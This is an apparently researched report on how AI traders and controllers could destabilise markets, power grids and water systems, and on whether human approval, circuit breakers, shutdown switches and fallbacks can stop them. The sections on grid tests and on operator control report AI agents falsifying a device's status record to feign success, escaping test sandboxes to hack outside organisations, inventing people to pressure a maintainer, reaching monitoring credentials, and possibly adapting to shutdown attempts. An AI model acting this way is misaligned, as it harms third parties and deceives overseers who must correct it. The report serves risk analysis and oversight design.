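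A more serious doubt is whether real firms' programs would be similar enough to collude. Every program in the experiment used the same algorithm and settings, though each learned separately. In an earlier draft, Dou and colleagues write that this similarity helps but isn't necessary. They also argue that firms would avoid upgrading to better algorithms, because their rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. They seem to overestimate the stability of cartels, since the first firm to upgrade would earn more until the others caught up, and trading firms spend heavily to gain that sort of lead. The draft fairly describes the study as a proof of concept.

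### What the agents shared

The experiments support different policies because their agents had different things in common.

| Experiment | Model | Instructions | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | Same in each session | Same | Separate signals, same record of trades |
| Ross and colleagues, 64 scenarios | Seven different models | Same | Same |
| Ross and colleagues, false commentary | Same in each market | Same | Same false messages |
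| Dou and colleagues | Same algorithm, trained separately | None | Same true value and past prices |

Supervisors could encourage firms to use more suppliers if agents move together because they share a model, but if the instructions are the cause, they would need to look at what firms tell their agents to do, whichever model they use. Hansen and Lee's results point to the instructions, since the same models went from never herding to herding in almost half of their decisions when the prompt changed.

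Neither policy would do much about shared information. Ross and colleagues did not test whether mixing different models would have helped in the market with false commentary. But all three models they tried there failed badly on their own, and in the same direction, so a mixture would probably have failed too. Better protection would come from agents that check claims against independent sources, or from enough traders who use other information and have the money to bet against the crowd.

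### Could AI traders steady markets?

There is a serious case that AI traders could make markets more stable. Fear and excitement have contributed to many bubbles and crashes, and AI agents don't have personal savings at stake or colleagues to envy. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could mean fewer bubbles caused by herding. Even when they told the models to act like typical people, driven partly by greed and fear, the agents behaved much as before. In Ross and colleagues' experimental market, AI traders with sound information brought prices back towards the asset's value after each jump. A market with many such traders might recover from a false rumour faster than a market of nervous people, provided the agents did not believe the rumour.

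But many sales in a crisis have little to do with emotion. In the Flash Crash, firms stopped buying because they had hit their risk limits or distrusted their data. An agent would have to obey the same limits and might do so more strictly than a person. Hansen and Lee's experiment could not test this, because no agent could go bankrupt or receive a demand to repay a loan. The agents made much the same decisions whether a unit of the play money was worth nothing or a million pounds.

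In *AI and financial stability*, the economist Danielsson (2025) writes that any investor must choose after a shock whether to run or stay. If the shock looks minor, the best response is to hold on or buy at the lower price, and AI that does this steadies the market. If a crisis looks likely, the best response is to sell before everyone else does. AI would be very good at selling first, so a crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours. Danielsson also expects AI to judge crises poorly, because they happen about once in 43 years and differ in their details, which leaves little to learn from. People also have little experience of crises, but their opinions vary more, so some are likely to buy when others sell.

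On this view, AI could make small disturbances milder and large ones worse, so years of calm markets would be little evidence of how AI traders would behave in a crisis.

Copying could also increase under stress. Nagaraj and Lee extend their common-shock model to agents that respond to each other and find that the more agents defer to their peers, the more the group amplifies any movement. For example, suppose each agent sells some shares for its own reasons and then adds half of the group's average sale. The average sale doubles, or grows fivefold if each agent adds 80% of the average instead. An experiment run in calm conditions might measure 50% and miss a rise to 80% in a crisis.

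### How far the results carry over to real markets

Unlike simulations of people, simulations of AI traders can test the same model a firm might use. But the simulated markets are much less realistic than the agents. Ross and colleagues' market had no borrowing and only one asset, whose value trading could not affect. In real markets, falling prices can bankrupt a company or force a fund to sell other assets. Real firms also give their agents private data and fixed limits, and change agents that lose money. These differences could make herding weaker or stronger than in the experiments.

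*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that its results are not forecasts of real crises. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) concludes that markets of language models do not resemble human ones and should not stand in for them. This is a problem for simulations that also use language models to play the human investors.

The experiments are therefore better evidence that AI traders can herd or collude than of how often they will. Dou and colleagues' finding may be the closest to current practice, because trading firms already use reinforcement learning and the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on it. The language-model results apply mostly to a future market, since FMSB knew of no firm using generative AI directly in trading.

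In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, announced *Project Logos* (2026). Two centres of its Innovation Hub are building a simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It will compare portfolio managers that use language models with others that follow fixed rules, and study how each group interprets information, invests and responds to constraints. The comparison is useful because ordinary algorithms can herd too, and supervisors need to know how much AI adds to the herding.

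BIS lists the project as ongoing and has not yet published results. The project aims partly to find out what makes agents act alike and whether they do so more under stress. Breeden said the work could also test possible remedies, such as building public goals into agents' objectives or limiting trading across the whole market when faulty AI causes a collapse. To help supervisors choose between policies, the project would need to vary the agents' model, instructions and information one at a time, which existing experiments have rarely done.

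## How could an AI error spread through a power grid or water system?

An error can affect a whole power grid within seconds because every generator and customer depends on the same balance of supply and demand. Water systems are mostly local, and their storage tanks often give staff hours to notice a mistake. Exchanges cancelled thousands of mistaken trades after the Flash Crash, but a burst pipe or a burnt-out transformer has to be repaired or replaced.

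### Errors in physical equipment

Utilities operate pumps, valves and breakers with computers and controllers known as operational technology. These controllers can do permanent damage. For example, a power line that carries too much current for too long overheats and may be ruined. If a large transformer is destroyed, the utility can wait two years or more for a new one.

A controller also depends on sensors, and a faulty sensor can give a reading that looks normal. This happened in December 2005 at Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in Missouri that pumped water to a hilltop reservoir and later released it through turbines. The pipes that held the level sensors had come loose, so the sensors read too low, and the automatic controls kept pumping water into a full reservoir. The backup sensors that should have stopped the pumps sat higher than the lowest part of the wall, so water poured over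 the top before reaching them. The wall collapsed, and about a billion gallons rushed down the mountain in under half an hour.

The controls at Taum Sauk followed simple rules. An AI controller with the same readings might have made the same mistake, or it might have detected that the reported water level was too low for how long the pumps had run. It would likely have detected this only if someone had given it the pumping time and trained it to compare that with the water level.

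### Frequency and inertia

Power grids store very little electricity, so generation has to match consumption almost exactly at every moment. The best measure of this balance is frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes per second. The North American standard is 60 hertz (Hz), and the large generators all spin in step with it.

When a power plant fails, the other generators make up the missing power for a moment from the energy of their own rotation. This slows them down, and the frequency falls. A sudden drop in consumption has the opposite effect. Inertia is the resistance of all this spinning machinery to a change in speed. Engineers express it as H, the number of seconds for which the machines could supply their full rated output from their rotation alone. If their combined rating is S, the stored energy is H × S, and losing an amount of generation P makes the frequency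 f fall at an initial rate of

f × P / (2 × H × S)

The formula has a 2 because the energy depends on the square of the speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the energy. On a 50 GW grid with an H of 4 seconds, losing 1 GW gives 60 × 1 / (2 × 4 × 50), or 0.15 Hz per second. Solar panels and batteries have no large spinning parts, so they add inertia only if engineers program them to imitate it. If solar panels and batteries replaced enough conventional plants to halve H, the frequency would fall twice as fast.

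Grid operators follow a rule called N-1, which requires the system to survive the loss of any single component, such as its largest generator or a major line. They run contingency analysis and keep spare generation ready to replace what they might lose. Some prepare for more than one loss at a time. Texas, for example, plans for the sudden loss of about 2.8 GW, roughly the output of two nuclear reactors.

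### Five thousand batteries with one fault

N-1 offers little protection against a fault in software that many devices share. Suppose one AI system runs 5,000 batteries of 1 MW each. No single battery is large enough to worry a grid operator. But if the AI misreads a forecast and all 5,000 stop discharging at once, the grid loses 5 GW and the frequency starts to fall at 0.75 Hz per second. Half as many batteries could have the same effect by switching from discharging to charging.

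The table applies Texas's settings to the 50 GW example. The fastest reserves in Texas, mostly batteries, must reach full output within a quarter of a second after the frequency falls to 59.85 Hz. At 59.3 Hz, relays start disconnecting customers to save the rest of the grid. The times in the table assume that the frequency keeps falling at its initial rate.

| | 1 GW lost | 5 GW lost |
|---|---|---|
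| Initial fall in frequency | 0.15 Hz per second | 0.75 Hz per second |
| Frequency reaches 59.85 Hz | 1 second | 0.2 seconds |
| Fastest reserves reach full output | 1.25 seconds | 0.45 seconds |
| Frequency reaches 59.3 Hz if nothing responds | 4.7 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

An operator needs several seconds to notice an alarm, and usually minutes to work out the cause and act. No one could intervene in time in either case, so the outcome depends on automatic responses. Fast reserves can easily cover a 1 GW loss. If the grid had 2.8 GW of them, a 5 GW loss would still leave a gap of 2.2 GW, and the frequency would reach 59.3 Hz about 1.5 seconds after the error. Relays would then cut off 5% of demand, or 2.5 GW, just enough to close the gap. Hundreds of thousands of homes would lose power, but the grid would probably survive.

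That estimate leaves out the help from other power plants within a few seconds, which would slow the fall. But it is too optimistic in one respect, because the faulty batteries might be the ones the grid was counting on for fast reserves. The AI could also correct its mistake a few seconds later and restore 5 GW all at once, after the relays had already cut demand.

A product would have to be very popular to cause a 5 GW error. Texas has well over 10 GW of batteries, but their owners use software from several companies. But much simpler devices have created the same kind of danger. German rules once required small solar installations to disconnect when the frequency rose to 50.2 Hz, slightly above Europe's standard of 50 Hz. By 2011, there were so many that several gigawatts could have shut off at once on a sunny day. Under a 2012 regulation, network companies adjusted more than 300,000 installations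 to disconnect at different frequencies.

Large blocks of demand have also disappeared suddenly. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that data centres in Northern Virginia dropped 3.8 GW on July 22, 2026, the largest such event in the history of the grid operator PJM. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) puts the loss at 3 GW within seconds and points to a similar event that NERC investigated in 2024. In that case, a faulty line caused a series of brief voltage dips, and about 60 data centres switched to backup power, removing 1.5 GW of demand from the grid. Many owners had bought protective equipment with similar settings, which counted the dips and disconnected after the third, with no AI making the decision.

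PJM belongs to the eastern grid, which is roughly ten times the size of the one in the example. Losing 3.8 GW of demand there would initially raise the frequency by only about 0.06 Hz per second, compared with 0.57 on the smaller grid. A shared fault is therefore most dangerous on small or isolated grids, or when little conventional generation is running.

One remedy is to limit how quickly a group of batteries can change its output. If the 5,000 batteries had to spread any change over ten minutes, the error would remove about 8 MW per second. Other plants could keep up with that, and an operator would have time to step in. The limit would need an exception for emergencies that require batteries to act fast.

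Errors can also spread through overloaded lines, as they did in the 2003 blackout. This kind of failure usually starts more slowly, because a line can often carry a moderate overload for many minutes. Operators might therefore have time to reverse an AI system's bad switching plan, provided they could see the overload and knew what had caused it.

### Hours to notice in a water system

Treatment plants add chemicals such as chlorine to water, which then often sits in a tank before it reaches customers. Suppose a town's tank holds 12 hours' supply and an AI controller raises the chlorine dose from 1 to 11 milligrams per litre. If the water in the tank mixes completely, the concentration leaving it after t hours is

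1 + 10 × (1 − e^(−t/12))

It reaches 1.8 milligrams after one hour and passes 4, the federal limit for the yearly average, after a little over four hours. A person who checked the tank every two hours would probably catch the mistake before it did much harm. Customers whose pipes branch off before the tank would have less time.

In February 2021, a water plant operator in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for lye, which controls acidity, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million and immediately changed it back. Officials said the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach customers. They blamed an intruder, but a former city manager later said an employee had probably made a mistake. Either way, the slow pace of the system made the error easy to correct.

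Those hours are useful only if someone measures the right thing and acts on the result. In July 1988, a driver delivered 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate into the wrong tank at an unstaffed treatment works near Camelford, England. About 20,000 people received contaminated water. Complaints started that evening, but the public did not learn the cause for more than two weeks. An AI system that replaced a plant's staff could make such a delay more likely, even if it made fewer mistakes than they did.

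Some failures in water systems happen fast. If a valve suddenly stops water moving at one metre per second, the pressure in a stiff pipe can jump by about ten atmospheres, enough to burst a weak one. Engineers prevent this with slow-closing valves and other mechanical protection, which works whatever the software does.

About 50,000 separate systems supply American communities with water, so a wrong chemical dose in one city does not flow to the next. An AI error could affect many systems at once if they all used the same faulty product, or if the error caused a long power cut, since pumps and treatment plants need electricity.

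### What AI could improve

Utilities have good reasons to want AI despite these dangers. Southern California Edison's AWARE system monitors the electrical waveform for small distortions that may show equipment is under stress before it fails (T&D World, 2025). An early warning might let a crew replace a part before it starts a fire or cuts power to a neighbourhood. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, expects machine learning to improve its forecasts and help operators make faster decisions at critical moments (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025).

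AI could also get more out of existing power lines. Operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing the output of power plants, but this costs money. Sometimes they can instead change how equipment connects inside a substation, which costs almost nothing because it only means operating a switch remotely. But there are many arrangements to choose from. According to *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a substation with seven connections has 55 possible arrangements, and a larger one can have more than 65,000. No current method can find the best combination for a large grid, so operators rely on what has worked before.

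A grid that can carry its load only because an AI keeps finding clever ways to configure it has less room for error when the AI fails. In September 2026, Utility Dive reported that New York regulators had audited utilities' use of AI and warned of a "growing dependency".

### Tests of AI grid controllers

Most experiments on AI grid control use Grid2Op, a simulator from France's grid operator, RTE. An AI controller learns by trial and error to keep a simulated grid running while demand changes and lines fail. Marchesini and colleagues worked with several European grid operators to build a standard set of tests on Grid2Op, in which a controller must run a grid for a month in five-minute steps. Existing learning methods did poorly on the tests, but much better when combined with simple rules that human operators use, such as reconnecting a line once it is available and otherwise leaving a healthy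 grid alone.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested how an AI controller handles bad data. They left a small simulated grid unchanged but altered the measurements the controller received. Some readings dropped to zero and others were wrong, for half an hour on average. When a new fault had a 20% chance of appearing at each step, the controller kept the grid running for about 95% as long as it did with clean data. However, it took more actions to get similar results, which would wear out real equipment. One kind of deliberate interference cut its performance to less than 30% of normal, so random faults are a poor test of the worst case.

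Controllers may also fail when the grid changes. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a plain AI controller on a small grid for up to 200 steps. It lasted about 164 steps on average in normal conditions but only 50 after a line failed. Malik then added a safety check that simulated each action and blocked any that would overload a line, which raised the average after a line failure to 158.

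Malik's numbers deserve little weight. The paper still contains drafting notes, and the controller could only disconnect lines or leave them alone, which are poor options after a failure. The plain controller also lasted all 200 steps in a separate test on a larger grid. A 2025 survey, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, is better evidence for the general concern. In its experiments, controllers struggled when an opponent disrupted the grid, and it describes a significant gap between these test grids and real ones.

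In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) asked nine language models to manage a simulated house before, during and after a power cut. With their original instructions, the agents repaired between 20% and 96% of the faults that remained when the power came back. One agent turned off the fridge, although it was labelled critical. Another could not reconnect a television plug, so it changed the plug's recorded status to "online" and then treated that record as proof of success. A similar false record for a medical device or a pump could hide a dangerous failure from the people and software that rely on it.

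Changing the instructions solved some problems and caused others. When Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used a program to improve the instructions, six of the nine models saved more battery power but supplied less electricity to critical devices. One agent learned not to charge the electric car while the car was powering the house, then kept following that rule after the power returned. The study did not include the most capable models of late 2026, which would probably do better. It also covered only a house, which is far simpler than a grid control room.

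### Guidance for operators

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives voluntary advice to companies that use AI in operational technology. CISA is the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, mainly from cyberattacks. The advice has four parts: understand the technology, check that there is a good reason to use it, make clear who is responsible for it, and plan for its failure.

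The agencies' strongest warning concerns language models, which they write "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They see more of a role for predictive models that work close to the equipment, for instance to spot unusual readings. Their other recommendations include:

- Limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop.
- Set thresholds at which a process goes back to ordinary automation or manual control, and make sure that staff keep the skills to run it.
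- Send data out of the control network for the AI to analyse, so that the AI does not need permanent access to that network.
- Check the AI's output against other sensors, or even against what staff can see, hear and feel.

Independent sensors would have helped at Taum Sauk, and they matter as much for automatic safety checks. In a simulation from *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), a check that relied on the same falsified data as the AI approved 95% of unsafe requests, compared with 3% for a check that used independent meters.

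The advice to keep people in the loop suits a water plant better than a battery fleet. Waiting for a person to approve every chemical dose does little harm, but if a person had to approve every battery response, the batteries would respond long after the grid's frequency had collapsed. CISA and its partners recognise that problems can escalate before operators know about them, and that AI may be too slow for some equipment. For the fastest tasks, people can realistically only approve the limits in advance and leave simple, well-tested automation to enforce them.

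American agencies have since begun more detailed work. In April 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards, announced plans for a guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes the plan, which covers predictable behaviour, rigorous testing and systems that fail safely. The work is at an early stage, and NIST is asking operators for examples and for gaps in existing advice.

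The Energy Department has worked with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to build places to test AI. In April, CESER (2026), the department's energy security office, launched the Mjölnir testbed, where utilities can upload a model to see how it performs under attack. In July, CESER (2026) announced Stormbreaker, which tests language models and agents in simulated power systems. It can change one thing at a time, such as the instructions or the tools, or make a task harder until the model fails. This approach would catch problems that a single fixed test could miss, like those that new instructions caused in the smart-home experiment.

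NERC's most urgent recent work deals with data centres as users of electricity. Its *Level 3 Alert* (2026), issued in May at its highest level of warning, sets out how grid companies should study, monitor and control these loads. NERC has also published a non-binding guideline, and Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes both the alert and the guideline as a bridge to future mandatory standards. Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to federal regulators in November. Rules that keep data centres connected through brief disturbances would make sudden losses like the one in July less likely, but they would not govern an AI system that controls batteries or switches lines.

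## Can operators and regulators stop an AI system that goes wrong?

Operators can stop a faulty AI system if they notice the fault in time and have another way to do its work. In two incidents in 2026, AI agents attacked outside organisations during security tests, and the testers noticed late. The main safeguards against similar incidents in a bank, market or utility are human approval, circuit breakers and shutdown switches. These all act while a system is running, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that such safeguards cannot reduce the risk of the worst failures.

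### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In mid-2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off the safeguards that normally limit such work and given the agents no direct access to the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and, though nobody had told them to attack another company, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test.

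The agents entered Hugging Face's servers on July 9, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on July 21. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert from a monitoring tool on June 27, twelve days before the break-in. On-call staff investigated and decided they didn't need to stop the test. A month before the alert, another OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

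The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

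AISI ended every run within an hour of a security alert on July 28, but the unauthorised actions had begun on July 25. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no live monitoring designed for this test.

Impossible tasks may have contributed to both incidents. Fortune reports that in May, OpenAI's researchers gave agents tasks that should have been impossible within the limits of the test environment. At AISI, mistakes in the instructions for some runs led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond its task. AISI doubts that this is the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Impossible tasks are still a risk in critical systems, where operators can easily assign them by accident. For example, a bank's agent told to keep every account funded will eventually face a day when there isn't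 enough cash.

Asking the agent about its plans would not have been a reliable check. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the AISI test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

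Neither agent was running a critical system. Both tests asked for hacking and removed the usual safeguards, so they are poor evidence of how often a payment agent would misbehave. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), but a bank should not expect a similar rate. Such behaviour also seems rare in Anthropic's records. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found no cases as serious as four it already knew about. All four came from security tests that a single outside partner had built and mistakenly connected to the real internet.

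AI agents have also taken part in an attack on banks, but a person directed them. Cyberattacks reportedly targeted at least nine South Korean banks from late September 2026. The security company CrowdStrike attributed the campaign to one person, probably in China, who used a hacking agent and Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). One of the banks, Shinhan, said the attack had exposed the personal information of about 25,000 customers. This was misuse, and the agents apparently did what their user wanted. The banks could not have stopped the attack by shutting down their own AI, because the agents belonged to the attacker.

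The Federal Reserve and other American regulators are questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

### Human approval

The most familiar safeguard is to have a person approve each action. Some tasks are too fast for this. Batteries, for example, must respond to a falling grid frequency in a quarter of a second. Many other tasks are slow enough for a person to approve any one action, but involve too many actions for a person to approve them all.

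Suppose a bank's agent proposes 20,000 transfers a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one. The checks take about 167 hours a day, so the bank needs 21 people checking transfers full-time for eight hours a day. If one transfer in 10,000 is wrong, each reviewer will see a mistake about once every ten working days. Reviewers will approve thousands of correct transfers between mistakes, which gives them little practice at spotting a wrong one.

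People also tend to trust a computer that is usually right, a habit psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students using it missed the problem about 40% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

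Students are not trained bank staff, but related experiments with professional pilots found the same kinds of error. AI agents could make the problem worse, because they can write a fluent justification for each request. A reviewer who reads only the justification has no independent evidence, such as the gauges the students had.

Banks could test their reviewers by mixing deliberately wrong requests in with the real ones. Airport security services do this by occasionally showing X-ray screeners false images of weapons. Managers learn how much the screeners miss, and the screeners see threats often enough to keep looking for them. A bank would have to make sure its false requests could never turn into real payments.

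In June 2026, Breeden said that having a person in the loop for every action an AI agent takes in trading and payments was "unlikely to be realistic". She suggested that regulators may need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. Danielsson is more sceptical, and thinks a firm's promise always to keep a human in the loop is usually not credible if dropping the human would save a lot of money. Managers come to trust AI on simple tasks and then give it harder ones. Google did roughly this in its data centres, though staff there kept watch after the AI took over the controls.

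Human approval did work in the AISI incident. The maintainer was looking at one proposed change to a familiar project, had no quota to meet, and had good reason to be wary of strangers. A bank can create similar conditions by requiring approval only for a few large or unusual actions. If 400 of the 20,000 transfers account for most of the money, two people could spend more than two minutes on each. The agent could get around this rule without ill intent, for example by splitting a large transfer into small ones because they go through faster, so the rule has to count related transfers together.

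The OpenAI case is less encouraging, because a person did look at the warning and let the test continue, even though a test is easy to stop. If the same alert had concerned the agent that makes a bank's payments, the staff on duty would have had more reason to wait, knowing that stopping it could leave thousands of customers unpaid.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker removes that hesitation by pausing trading automatically. The United States introduced market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day. (The first two pauses don't apply late in the afternoon.)

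A trading pause gives people time to check whether the news is true and gives buyers time to find money. In the Flash Crash, a five-second pause was enough for the price of E-mini futures to start recovering. A pause would help less with a fault in an AI model that many firms share. Knight Capital needed 45 minutes to stop its own malfunctioning router, and a hundred firms might need far longer to work out that they had the same problem. If the fault remained when trading resumed, the agents would keep selling.

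Circuit breakers can also speed up the fall they are supposed to interrupt, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a fund has to raise cash today, and the market is down 6%. If the fall reaches 7%, the fund will be unable to sell for 15 minutes and can't be sure of the price afterwards, so it sells now. Its sale pushes the market closer to the 7% threshold, which gives other sellers a stronger reason to hurry.

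The evidence for the magnet effect is mixed. In a 2003 paper, Cho, Russell and colleagues studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which then barred any share from moving more than 7% in a day. They found that prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of acceleration toward the lower limit. In the United States, the market-wide circuit breaker paused trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A review by exchanges and other market participants concluded that the pauses had calmed trading and found no significant magnet effect.

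China had a much worse experience with trading halts. From January 1, 2016, its stock exchanges paused trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved 5% and closed for the day if it moved 7%.

| | January 4 | January 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Index reaches 5% fall and trading pauses | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index reaches 7% fall and the market closes | About 6 minutes later | About 2 minutes later |

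On January 7, investors could trade for less than 15 minutes. That evening, the regulator suspended the circuit breaker after four trading days in operation and cited the magnet effect as a reason.

The breaker's design was partly to blame. Its two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so after the first pause investors knew that the market might close within minutes. American thresholds are six or seven points apart. Investors also had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Chinese shares rose about 2% on the day after the breaker was suspended but fell about 5% on the next trading day, so the breaker had not caused the whole slide.

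AI traders could strengthen the magnet effect, because they could continuously estimate the chance of a pause and act on it faster than people. Danielsson warns that AI may anticipate attempts to shut it down and adapt to them. An agent could do this without caring about its own survival. It could learn from past prices that selling at a 5% fall is more profitable than being unable to sell at 7%.

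Danielsson proposes that a central bank commit in advance to step in automatically if prices fall by a set amount. Traders rush to sell before a pause they expect, but they would have less reason to rush if they knew there would be a buyer. Strategies that pay off only if prices fall beyond the set amount would stop being worthwhile. The danger is that traders would take more risk knowing that the central bank will limit their losses, and Danielsson accepts that a poorly designed rule would encourage this.

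None of this carries over easily to infrastructure. Investors can wait 15 minutes to sell a share, but a power grid has to keep supply and demand in balance during any pause.

### Shutdown switches

A shutdown switch quickly disables an AI system's control. In trading, it usually cancels all of a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. European rules have required algorithmic trading firms to have one since 2018. Some American state lawmakers have taken up the idea for AI in critical infrastructure.

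Knight Capital's failure is the best argument for having a kill switch. Its technicians tried to repair the live system while it was losing about $10 million a minute. With a switch, they could have turned the program off without first understanding the fault. Knight would still have owned the shares its router had already bought, because a switch can't reverse earlier actions.

Knight was one firm among many, and other traders could take its place. Danielsson's objection applies when AI does much of the work in a whole market. He argues that authorities can't simply turn AI systems off the way they suspend trading, because firms depend on the systems to function and systems at different institutions interact. Shutting them down might cause more disruption than leaving them on.

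In a falling market, the most likely disruption is a loss of liquidity, meaning that sellers can no longer find enough buyers near the current price. Suppose traders are offering to buy 10 million shares at prices within 5% of the latest one, and AI agents made the offers for 7 million of those shares. The market can absorb a sale of 5 million shares within that range. If a regulator switches off the AI traders, offers for only 3 million shares remain, and the same sale pushes the price down by more than 5%. The Flash Crash became severe in much the same way when trading firms switched off their own programs.

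The switch would remove AI sellers as well as buyers, so its effect depends on what the agents are doing. Turning them off would help if most of them are dumping shares because of a false report, but it would make the fall worse if most are buying while frightened people sell. A regulator would have only minutes to find out which is happening, using data that supervisors mostly don't collect today.

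Measures similar to blocking only the sales have a poor record. In September 2008, the SEC banned short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall, in about 800 financial stocks. Trading in those stocks became more expensive, and most later research found that the ban did little to support their prices.

If a bank turns off the AI agent that moves its cash and has no replacement ready, it stops paying other banks, the same harm a faulty agent might have caused by holding payments back. If the supplier of a popular model turned it off for every customer, the shutdown would disrupt them all at once. An off switch is therefore safest when it can disable only some of an agent's functions. A bank that can withdraw an agent's power to send large payments while leaving its other functions running has less to fear from using the switch and is likely to use it sooner.

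The shutdown switch also has to be out of the agent's reach. Axios reports that during the Hugging Face episode, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud infrastructure and could read its security monitoring tool's credentials. A bank that ran its payment agent, monitoring and shutdown switch on the same network could lose all three to one failure.

### A fallback that staff can operate

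Turning off an AI system is much easier if something else can do its job. When attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, the utilities restored it within hours by sending crews to operate the substations by hand. The utilities could no longer use their control software, but they still had equipment that worked without it and people who knew how to operate that equipment.

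Automation tends to reduce this kind of reserve. Danielsson expects AI to eliminate many junior jobs in risk and operations, which would weaken banks' ability to oversee their systems. The loss would be hard to see at first, because in the year after a bank automates its cash management, the staff who used to do the work are still there and could take over again. Ten years later, most will have left, and their successors may never have done the work themselves.

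A backup computer that runs the same software can fail in the same way as the main one, as FirstEnergy found in 2003 when its backup server inherited the stalled alarm program. A second copy of a faulty AI model would probably make the same mistakes. Breeden has asked whether key financial firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their main systems quickly from scratch. She also suggested that one institution might take over another's basic functions, and pointed to Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, which began in 2022. She was talking about recovery from cyberattacks, but a bank that has had to turn off its AI needs much the same things.

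Fallback arrangements cost money every year and may never be used, but they don't have to match normal service. A bank that usually sends 50,000 payments a day might find that 500 of them account for nine-tenths of the value. A small team could send those by hand while the rest wait until the next day. Regular drills, such as turning off the AI on a quiet Sunday, would show whether the team could do this and what might go wrong.

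A bank could not turn to another bank for help if a fault in a shared model had disabled both. Breeden wants authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than they have so far, and to improve the stress tests that measure its effects.

### Irreversible harm

Nagaraj and Lee make a more general case against relying on safeguards that act while an AI system is running. Their model has three types of control. Review catches harmful actions, reversal undoes them, and prevention removes an agent's ability to cause harm or limits how much it can cause. They prove that if an event is irreversible and hits many agents at once, neither review nor reversal reduces the average loss in the worst cases.

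Their formula extends the loss floor for a common shock. In a large group of agents, the average worst-case loss per agent is

g × θ × (1 − c) × Λ/(1 − τ) + μ

Here g is the share of agents exposed to the event, θ is the harm it does to each of them, Λ is how often the event happens, and c is the share of the harm that prevention removes. As before, τ marks where the worst cases begin, and μ is the average cost of failures that affect one agent at a time.

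Suppose the event does 100 units of harm to every agent and happens in 0.5% of years. Leaving μ aside, the average loss in the worst 5% of years is 100 × 0.005/0.05, or 10 units per agent. This average falls to 5 if firms take the dangerous permission away from half of their agents, or to 1 if they instead cap the harm at a tenth of its former size. The formula has no term for monitoring or recovery speed, so improving either doesn't change the result.

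Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion about the chance that the event ever happens. With a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one such event in 20 years is about 2%. The firms' choice of monitoring policy doesn't affect that chance, which would fall only if the annual risk fell.

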